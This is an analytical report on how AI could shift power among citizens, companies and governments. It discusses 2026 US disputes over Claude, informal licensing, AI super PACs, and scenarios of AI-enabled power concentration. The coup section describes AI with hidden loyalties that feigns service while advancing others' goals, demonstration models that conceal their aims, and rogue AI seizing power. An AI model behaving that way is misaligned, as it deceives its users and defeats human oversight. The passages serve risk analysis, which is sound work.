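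This supports the earlier objection to Harari, though the same reply applies: the economy still needed these men. Defenders of the leverage argument can add that the remaining soldiers were human and could disobey, and that fifty years is a short time. Even so, conscription is better evidence that mass armies helped people win the vote than that people lose the vote when mass armies disappear.

### When British wages stood still

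Early industrial Britain shows how long people can wait to gain from a new technology. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, think wages grew faster. Irwin and colleagues date the pause in wage growth to about 1790–1830. They emphasise that power looms made hand-weavers' skills less valuable, and that the weavers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

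Workers also had little political power. For most of this period Parliament banned trade unions, and it sent thousands of soldiers against workers who broke machines. The reform of 1832 still left about four in five men in England and Wales without a vote. Conditions later improved. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927 and became more progressive. This fits their view that extending the vote led to redistribution, but historians dispute the inequality estimates, and the First World War accounts for much of the rise in taxes.

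Wages began to keep up with output around the middle of the century, before most working men could vote, which casts doubt on the hope that voting alone will be enough. It is more likely that wages rose because growing industries needed more workers. If AI replaced workers at almost everything, no such recovery would follow.

The comparison with industrializing Britain is a good one if AI displaces some workers and later creates new jobs for others. Even then, someone who started work at 15 could be 55 before wages recovered. The comparison is a poor guide to full automation, because British employers never stopped needing people. Today's workers, unlike the hand-weavers, can also vote while they wait for wages to recover.

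### Could citizens keep the power they have?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) assume that an elite can't take the vote back once it has given it. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops this assumption. It argues that redistribution gives the rich a motive for a coup, and that very unequal countries may alternate between democracy and dictatorship.

The automated country in the table shows how existing rights might still protect people. If its workers already have the vote, the owners pay 530 a year and can save most of that by seizing power. But suppose they lose everything if the coup fails. If $f$ is the chance of failure, a coup pays only if

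$$1{,}900f + 39(1-f) < 530$$

which means that $f$ has to be below about 26%. Courts, journalists, rival politicians and disobedient officers don't have to make a coup impossible. In this example they only have to make it fail more than about one time in four. Unfortunately, some of these people are among those whom AI might replace.

Democracies usually end because elected leaders weaken them step by step, not because of a coup. According to research cited by von Knebel, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and only about a fifth of democracies that begin to do so avoid a breakdown.

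Pensioners are probably the best evidence that people can keep political power without being useful to the state. Most of them don't work, they can't fight, and they cost governments a lot of money. But they vote in large numbers, and few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Pensioners also have powerful allies, however, because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would live on public money. They would have overwhelming numbers at an election, but no indispensable workers to support them.

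Norms and institutions also affect who holds power. *How to Contain the Oligarchs* (Lingelbach and Rodríguez Guerra, 2026) gives examples of democracies that separated private fortunes from public power, from ancient Greece to New Deal America and present-day Hungary. In all of these places, though, the rich still depended on other people's work. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions are slow to change, but think material incentives outweigh them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming made almost all societies hierarchical and that industry then made them freer.

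Democracy may also be worth keeping for its results. von Knebel cites an estimate that countries which become democracies end up with about 20% higher GDP per person. If that is because democracies educate their people better, AI could erase the advantage. But if it is because voters can remove bad rulers, the advantage might survive, since a dictator with excellent AI can still pursue terrible goals.

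Voters could also redistribute wealth early, while they still have leverage. Irwin and colleagues argue for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But having the vote doesn't guarantee much redistribution. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013) that democracy raises tax revenue but has no consistent effect on inequality. This may be because rich people capture the government or because the middle class gets most of the benefits.

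Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if people live on payments from the state, the state gains economic power over them, and a government that wants to punish its opponents can threaten their income. This seems right, but it is a stronger objection to some kinds of redistribution than to others, because a government can stop a monthly payment more easily than it can confiscate shares from millions of people.

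AI could also give citizens new leverage. A local newspaper with one reporter could have an AI read every contract the council signs and look for payments to councillors' relatives. People affected by the same bad decision could find each other and agree on what to ask for. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with automated institutions. Drago and Laine are interested in similar tools, but expect AI to replace workers before they are ready. The tools would work best while elections and courts still function, because people have to be able to act on what they find. Governments could use similar AI to identify the organisers of a protest before it starts.

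## Companies and governments in contest, and whether the state is weakening

Voting gives people little power if the government they elect can't make powerful companies obey it. For about thirty years, some writers have predicted that digital technology would take this ability away from governments. Others expect AI to give governments more control over companies and citizens than they have ever had. In 2026 the American government mostly got AI companies to do what it wanted, but partly by using unpublished rules and powers that the courts were reluctant to review.

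### Why states might weaken

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg argued that technology determines how much a government can take from people. A factory can't move, so industrial-age governments could tax it heavily. They predicted that computers and encryption would let talented people earn money anywhere and hide it from tax collectors. Governments would then have to compete for rich residents, and the welfare state would run out of money.

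Rich people have moved a lot of wealth to tax havens, but the larger prediction has not come true so far. Taxes took about a third of GDP in the average OECD country when the book came out, and they still do. AI also fits the theory badly in one way, because a data centre can't move, and the government of the country where it stands can tax it or cut off its power. Shares in the company that owns it are much easier to move, though.

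A newer version of the prediction is about companies. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argued in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that AI threatens the position of nation-states in world politics. Bremmer calls the emerging order "technopolar". He explains in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it’s too late?* that a few private companies control AI and effectively make the rules for their part of the digital world. He adds that the United States and China each worry more about the other's lead in AI than about what the technology might do to their own authority.

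AI companies also have a great deal of money. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, and quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. But the American federal government spent almost $7 trillion that year, and it also has legal powers that companies lack, such as the power to arrest people.

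Bremmer has since changed his emphasis. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he introduces a follow-up essay about a "frightening fusion" of tech power and state power. If he is right, open conflict between a company and a government may be less worrying than their fusion, because in a conflict each still limits the other.

### Why states might become too strong

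A government can only tax or punish what it can see. The political scientist James C. Scott called this visibility "legibility", and Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AI to increase it enormously. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that at least matches the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work.) For example, police now usually look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but AI could watch every camera all the time.

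One result could be perfect enforcement of laws that nobody expected to be perfectly enforced. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who do it regularly, and police can choose to ignore them. A government that noticed every small offence could punish almost anyone it chose.

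But AI could also help people hide from the state. Bullock and colleagues suggest that it could create false identities and financial arrangements too complicated for inspectors to understand. Billions of AI agents might do more than any government could track. Companies or criminal groups that coordinated thousands of agents might become much more effective than the governments meant to control them.

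Bullock and colleagues treat the weak state and the overbearing state as opposite ways to lose a free society. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from a 2019 book by Acemoglu and Robinson. A free country needs a state strong enough to protect people and provide services, and citizens organised enough to control that state. The book calls a state that is too weak an absent Leviathan, and one whose citizens are too weak to control it a despotic Leviathan. A country can stay in the corridor as its state gets stronger if its citizens gain strength too.

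This means that the power of society and the power of the state both need measuring. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score them separately for each country through history. By 2019, Colombia scored about 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo scored about 3.2 for both. China leaves the corridor after 1949 because its state becomes too dominant, and the United States stays inside it with the state somewhat ahead. The language models were probably trained on the book that proposed the theory, so their scores are weak evidence for it.

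Better AI doesn't automatically make a government stronger, either. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a program that looked for fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not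 those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security, declaring the company a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the military and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without the restrictions.

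Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

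Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The courts have disagreed at every stage.

| Date in 2026 | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Suspends the government's measures | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
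| 25 September | | Rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

After the first two rulings, Anthropic couldn't get Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, MeriTalk reported. The appeal was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

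In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In a four-page memo that was its only justification, the Pentagon complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. But Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

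Two of the three judges on the Washington panel found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both had stressed at a hearing in May that AI is unpredictable. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

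If unpredictability is enough to justify designating a company a supply chain risk, a defence secretary could designate any AI company after a disagreement, because it applies to all of them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling broadens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what could get them excluded. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

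The Pentagon has a serious case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it. Voters can also remove a president, but not Anthropic's chief executive. This argument is weaker for surveillance, because the government that voters are supposed to control would be doing the surveillance. If the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do, "all lawful uses" could include many that voters never agreed to.

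The dispute is evidence that AI companies do not yet have more power than governments, at least in America. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because rivals wanted the work, and OpenAI announced a deal with it at about the time Anthropic lost its own. A single dominant AI company would have been in a much stronger position. But the government found it hard to do without Anthropic entirely. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, the company's new model.

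It is less clear whether the government remained accountable. The courts made it explain itself, and one judge overruled it. But the appeals court's decision could make other companies reluctant to refuse government demands. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If companies give up their restrictions on surveillance to avoid the same treatment, the state will have gained power over both companies and citizens.

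### Licensing without a licensing law

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order called this a "voluntary framework" and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully require licences without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

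On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are laws that restrict what foreigners can obtain, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Americans lost access too, perhaps because a company that sells to the public online may struggle to tell which users are foreign. The models came back on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare, a national security law publication.

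On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that OpenAI didn't think this should become the long-term default but considered it the best way to get the models to more people. Lawfare and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) both describe the result as "de facto" licensing.

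Why would a company obey a request that has no force in law? Suppose waiting for approval delays a release by 30 days. If the company refuses, there is a chance $p$ that the government blocks the model until a court rules. Anthropic's case in San Francisco took 171 days from filing to judgment. If each day off the market costs the same, the company does better to wait whenever

$$30 < 171p$$

or whenever the chance of a block is above about 18%. A company might therefore comply even if it were sure of winning in court. By the time it won, a rival might also have a better model. Faster courts would change this. The San Francisco court gave Anthropic temporary relief after 17 days, and a company that could count on that would lose less by refusing than by waiting. The court in Washington gave no such relief.

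Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the government was simply continuing its feud with Anthropic, and called the system arbitrary. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests a broader policy, though OpenAI's limited release was much milder than the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's model. Security can justify holding a model back, as it can when a lab limits its own releases, and Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

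Outsiders can't tell whether the government is using the arrangement for safety or for something else. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of company-specific interventions without clear rules. The James Madison Institute points out that when a laboratory needs the government's approval to earn revenue, the government can demand other things in return, which could eventually include limits on what a model may say. The state gained this power over companies without a vote in Congress, and citizens have no new way to check how it is used.

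Foreign competition may limit how far the government can restrict AI models. RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. An administration that wants American AI to lead therefore risks undermining that goal each time it holds a model back.

### State laws

American states have acted more openly, by passing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers,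 starting in 2028.

These laws show that legislatures can still regulate the industry, but their requirements are modest. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that threshold. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have set that maximum at $10 million. None of the three laws gives a state the routine power to approve a model before release, a power the federal government seems to have acquired informally.

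The advantage of these laws is that anyone can read them. A company can challenge them in court, and voters can punish the legislators who passed them. Journalists and researchers can also read the published safety frameworks to learn what a company has promised, so citizens gain some power along with the state.

The federal government could still override state AI laws. In 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A state can therefore have the power to regulate a company and still be unable to protect its law from the federal government.

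### The industry's money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules by giving money to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest AI super PAC networks disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, which has links to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed candidates who wanted stricter regulation. Public First, which Anthropic backs, favoured more safety rules.

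The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). About 42% of this, $21.3 million, was spent for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June, but said the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

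Crypto and AI groups did badly in the November elections, though most of the money spent on losing sides came from crypto. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the groups together spent $250 million over the whole campaign and lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races, including more than $64 million from crypto groups on a single Senate race in Ohio. The AI spending White lists looks much smaller.

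| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
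| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary, $612,000 against her later | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in the primary | Rutinel won |

Groups that want more AI safety rules had the clearest success, with their support for Rutinel. They also had failures, including their support for Marques, which the Public First network funded. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

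These defeats don't prove that money can't buy AI policy. Most of the losing industry-backed candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, so they might have lost by more without the industry's help. Voters were also angry about data centres, as *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who didn't get any.

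Political spending can also influence legislators without changing who wins. White describes a strategy of giving small amounts to near-certain winners, who may then feel some loyalty to the donor. And a legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one primary may decide not to regulate AI. This deterrent depends on fear, so public losses weaken it. But Leading the Future still had $34 million across its network shortly before the election, and it had routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Voters have less chance to object if they can't see who is paying.

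The elections are still evidence that AI wealth does not already control American politics. The industry was divided, and voters rejected some of the candidates it had supported. But the elections don't show what would happen if the companies were ten times richer.

### What American cases leave out

All of these contests took place in one country, mostly within a year and under one unusually combative president. They show that a rich and powerful state can force a leading AI company to withdraw a product, but they don't show whether a more cautious government would try.

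Cooperation also makes less news than conflict, so the published cases probably overstate how much companies and governments fight. A company that accepts the Pentagon's terms has no reason to sue, and a regulator who drops a proposal after a lobbyist's visit may leave no record. In 2026, AI companies still depended on American courts, electricity and customers, and the government still employed people to do most of its work. The predictions about much more capable AI remain untested.

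In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues combined records of Chinese government contracts with data on local protests and on the software that AI companies produced. They found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases made later unrest less likely.

It is hard to show that facial-recognition AI reduces unrest, because a government that buys cameras after a protest may also send more police. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. This is fairly good evidence that the purchases reduced unrest, though the places that bought more may have differed in other ways.

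Companies that won a contract also benefited, and went on to develop more software for both the government and commercial customers. So the state's demand for control helped pay for innovation, which could then give the state better tools. This looks more like the fusion that Bremmer fears than a contest. The Chinese state also has power over its companies, though that didn't make it more accountable to citizens. It showed this power in 2020, when it stopped the financial technology firm Ant Group from selling shares days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history.

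The study covers facial recognition in one authoritarian country, before chatbots and AI agents existed. A democracy that bought the same cameras would still have elections and independent courts. But the study shows that AI can strengthen a government against its people without replacing all its police, so its findings are more relevant to the near future than scenarios that require full automation.

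### Countries that depend on foreign AI

Most governments can't do what Washington did to Anthropic, because the companies and chips they rely on are abroad. The United States and China have about 90% of the world's computing power. Other countries often depend on a foreign company or government to keep supplying them.

The June withdrawal showed how quickly access can end. A decision in Washington cut users off from the two models for 19 days, over a dispute that didn't involve most of the affected countries. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies themselves could also cut off weaker states during a disagreement. A small country that wants to fine an AI company has to consider that the company might leave, whereas few companies would give up the American market.

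Governments have responded with plans for "digital sovereignty", meaning more control over the technology their countries use. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) points out that these governments still rely on data, computing and skilled people from elsewhere. South Korea, Britain and the European Union have projects that include running foreign models in domestic data centres. This gives them more control over their data, but how well it protects them from being cut off depends on what they rent. If a ministry reaches a model over the internet, the supplier can end access immediately. If it has its own chips and a copy of an open-weight model, nobody abroad can easily switch it off, though the government would still need new chips and better models eventually.

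AI can also strengthen a state in some ways while making it dependent on a foreign supplier. Suppose a country's tax office uses a foreign AI model to check every return, and tax evasion falls by half. The government has more money and more power over its citizens. But if it then dismisses most of its inspectors, it gives the supplier the power to stop it from collecting taxes. Keeping some inspectors would cost money every year but would let the office get through an interruption like the one in June.

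## Scenarios of control by a few, and what experts expect

Some researchers fear that a few people could use AI to escape every check on them, including courts, voters, rival companies and their own soldiers. That would be far more extreme than the contests of 2026. Many people who study AI take the danger seriously, but it has never happened, and their estimates of its likelihood are mostly guesses.

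### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that a chain of events makes sense and what it depends on, but not how likely it is. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about extinction and permanent loss of human influence rather than control by human elites. Each link in the chain needs its own evidence.

Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is

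$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

On the other hand, different scenarios can lead to the same outcome. If three independent scenarios each have a 10% chance of happening, there is about a 27% chance that at least one will. So finding a flaw in one scenario doesn't show that the outcome is unlikely.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, made up one such story for *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2029, an American company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Rivals, some of them in China, are only months behind, so the American government puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes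 to block Apex's merger with a rival, but the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035, the executives' systems filter nearly everything that officials and the public read, and the executives could seize power openly but have no need to.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which elections continue and people are getting rich. They vote for whoever offers them the most, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

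The Apex story could happen only if the company's lead lasts, the government merges the laboratories, officials rely on advisers from one supplier, and the advisers' bias goes unnoticed. If auditors or a competitor's model could detect the bias, the story might end in 2032 with a scandal. The experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued about basic income gives some reason to doubt that it is easy to steer opinion secretly, but it tested a restrained chatbot on ordinary users, not an adviser that a government had come to depend on.

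### Three routes that help each other

Hadshar describes three ways power could become extremely concentrated. A small group could use AI to seize control of institutions, such as a government or a leading company. The group could become so rich that institutions no longer constrain it. Or most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. This could happen because companies keep their AI secret or supply biased advisers, or simply because events move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow.

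Hadshar worries most about combinations of these. Control of a government makes it easier to get rich and to control information, and wealth buys political influence. A confused public is less likely to stop a group from gaining political control or wealth. None of these has to give a group complete control on its own. Even a group that seized the most powerful government in the world wouldn't control everything, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today.

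The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which route matters most. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the profile, she says her account is not a consensus view.

### Three ways AI could make coups easier

Mature democracies almost never have coups, and until now anyone attempting one has needed many people to help, or at least not to interfere. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways very advanced AI could remove this need.

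The army and civil service might use AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law. That leader would no longer need people who might refuse an illegal order.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users while secretly advancing somebody else's interests. Researchers have already built AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them, though only as demonstrations. Here, Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies, because each generation of AI may help build the next and could pass a hidden loyalty on to it.

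Finally, a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce that could mean. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips for about $10^{23}$ operations a second. Estimates of what a human brain does range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between

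$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^6 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}$$

copies, or between a million and ten billion. The range is enormous because nobody knows how much computing a brain does, but even a million expert advisers would be far more than any politician has now.

These scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and the AI's loyalty matters only once governments and armies rely on it for important work. They don't assume a single dominant laboratory, although having one would make the risk much higher. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, but they think the most plausible culprit is someone who at first wants something more modest.

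In a shorter post on the same work, Davidson and colleagues compare this danger with the more familiar worry that AI itself takes over. In both scenarios, superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power would be much harder for a rogue AI than many people in AI safety suggest. His doubts should apply to human plotters to some extent, but a president or a general, unlike a rogue AI, begins with legal authority over armed forces.

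### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by growing much faster than everyone else. If one economy grows at a rate $g_L$ and the rest of the world at $g_R$, then after $t$ years the ratio of their outputs is

$$\frac{L_t}{R_t} = \frac{L_0}{R_0}\left(\frac{1+g_L}{1+g_R}\right)^t$$

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If its economy grew by 5% a year and the rest of the world's by 2%, it would take about 38 years to reach half of world output. If the rates were 20% and 5%, it would take about eight years to reach half and 43 years to reach 99%.

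Tom Davidson considers a more dramatic possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI can do all work, mental and physical, an economy can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output, which pays for still more AI and robots. Growth might then get faster as the economy gets bigger. A simple formula for this is

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

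where $Y_0$ is starting output and $k$ sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The table uses $k = 0.001$ for a leading bloc that starts with 60% of world output, so it initially grows at 6% a year and everyone else at 4%.

| Years | Leading bloc | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

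Little seems to happen for ten years, and then the other countries become irrelevant within a few more years. The formula predicts infinite output soon afterwards, so it must eventually fail. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything.

He considers four things that could prevent this:

- **Trade.** If the other countries trade with each other, they grow as one large economy. With 75% of world output, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half to begin with. The United States and its allies together have that already, and AI could perhaps lift the United States past half alone.
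- **Dependence on others.** No country can make advanced chips by itself. A leader that stopped trading might see its output fall to a third for a while, though Davidson thinks a country that expected to dominate might accept that.
- **Copying.** Countries that are behind can copy inventions instead of making them, as China did when DeepSeek built on American training methods. If copying kept everyone's growth rates equal, the leader in the table would stay at 60%.
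- **Precedent.** If 51 members of a group of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do it again. Members who foresee this may refuse to start.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, and many of the resulting robots would be made there. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks that would take either a huge coordinated effort, such as a joint policy by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries, or a small group that had already seized power.

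A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that secrets will be much easier to keep once AI does the research, because there will be no human researchers to leak them. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest with a large enough head start, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Copying may also do little for the poorest countries. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, expects them to find it harder to export and to attract capital, so they might know how to build robots but not be able to afford them.

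A company would find it harder than a country to earn as much as the rest of the world combined, because no company today earns even 1% of world income. A company that earned 1% would have to double its income every year for about seven years to reach that point, if the rest of the world's income grew by 5% a year. It would also have to keep its government from taxing it, breaking it up or seizing it. Davidson considers dominance by a company less likely than dominance by a country, but "strikingly plausible".

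### Will growth be fast enough?

These calculations depend on growth rates that no advanced economy has ever had. Some people in the industry expect such rates, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and find 4% or 5% more reasonable. Growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years, while 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large.

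They argue that explosive growth needs five things at once. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy and speed up research enormously. People would have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes, rather than shift to goods and services that still need human workers or scarce materials. Someone would have to be able to buy the output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little damage. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

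People often answer such doubts by citing the Industrial Revolution, which raised British growth per person from about 0.07% to 1.02% a year, roughly fifteenfold. But in the centuries before, growth varied widely from year to year, and single years at ten times the average were fairly common. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, therefore measures the acceleration against these yearly swings. By that measure, a similar acceleration now would raise growth in the leading economies to only about 2.8%.

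Neither argument rules out faster growth later in the century, and a machine economy might not behave like any earlier one. But a group can become dangerously powerful without its country outgrowing the rest of the world, because staging a coup or capturing a government requires AI that is good at particular things, not an economy that doubles every year.

### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post from November that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed estimate, a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would multiply 23% by 0.5, which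 gives about 12%, and then add the risk from cases where either condition fails.

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two that contribute most are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

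The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports that reasoning. It also helps explain the worry about heads of government, since officials brought it about without a licensing law. But a government that can stop a laboratory from selling a model may not know how the laboratory uses it internally.

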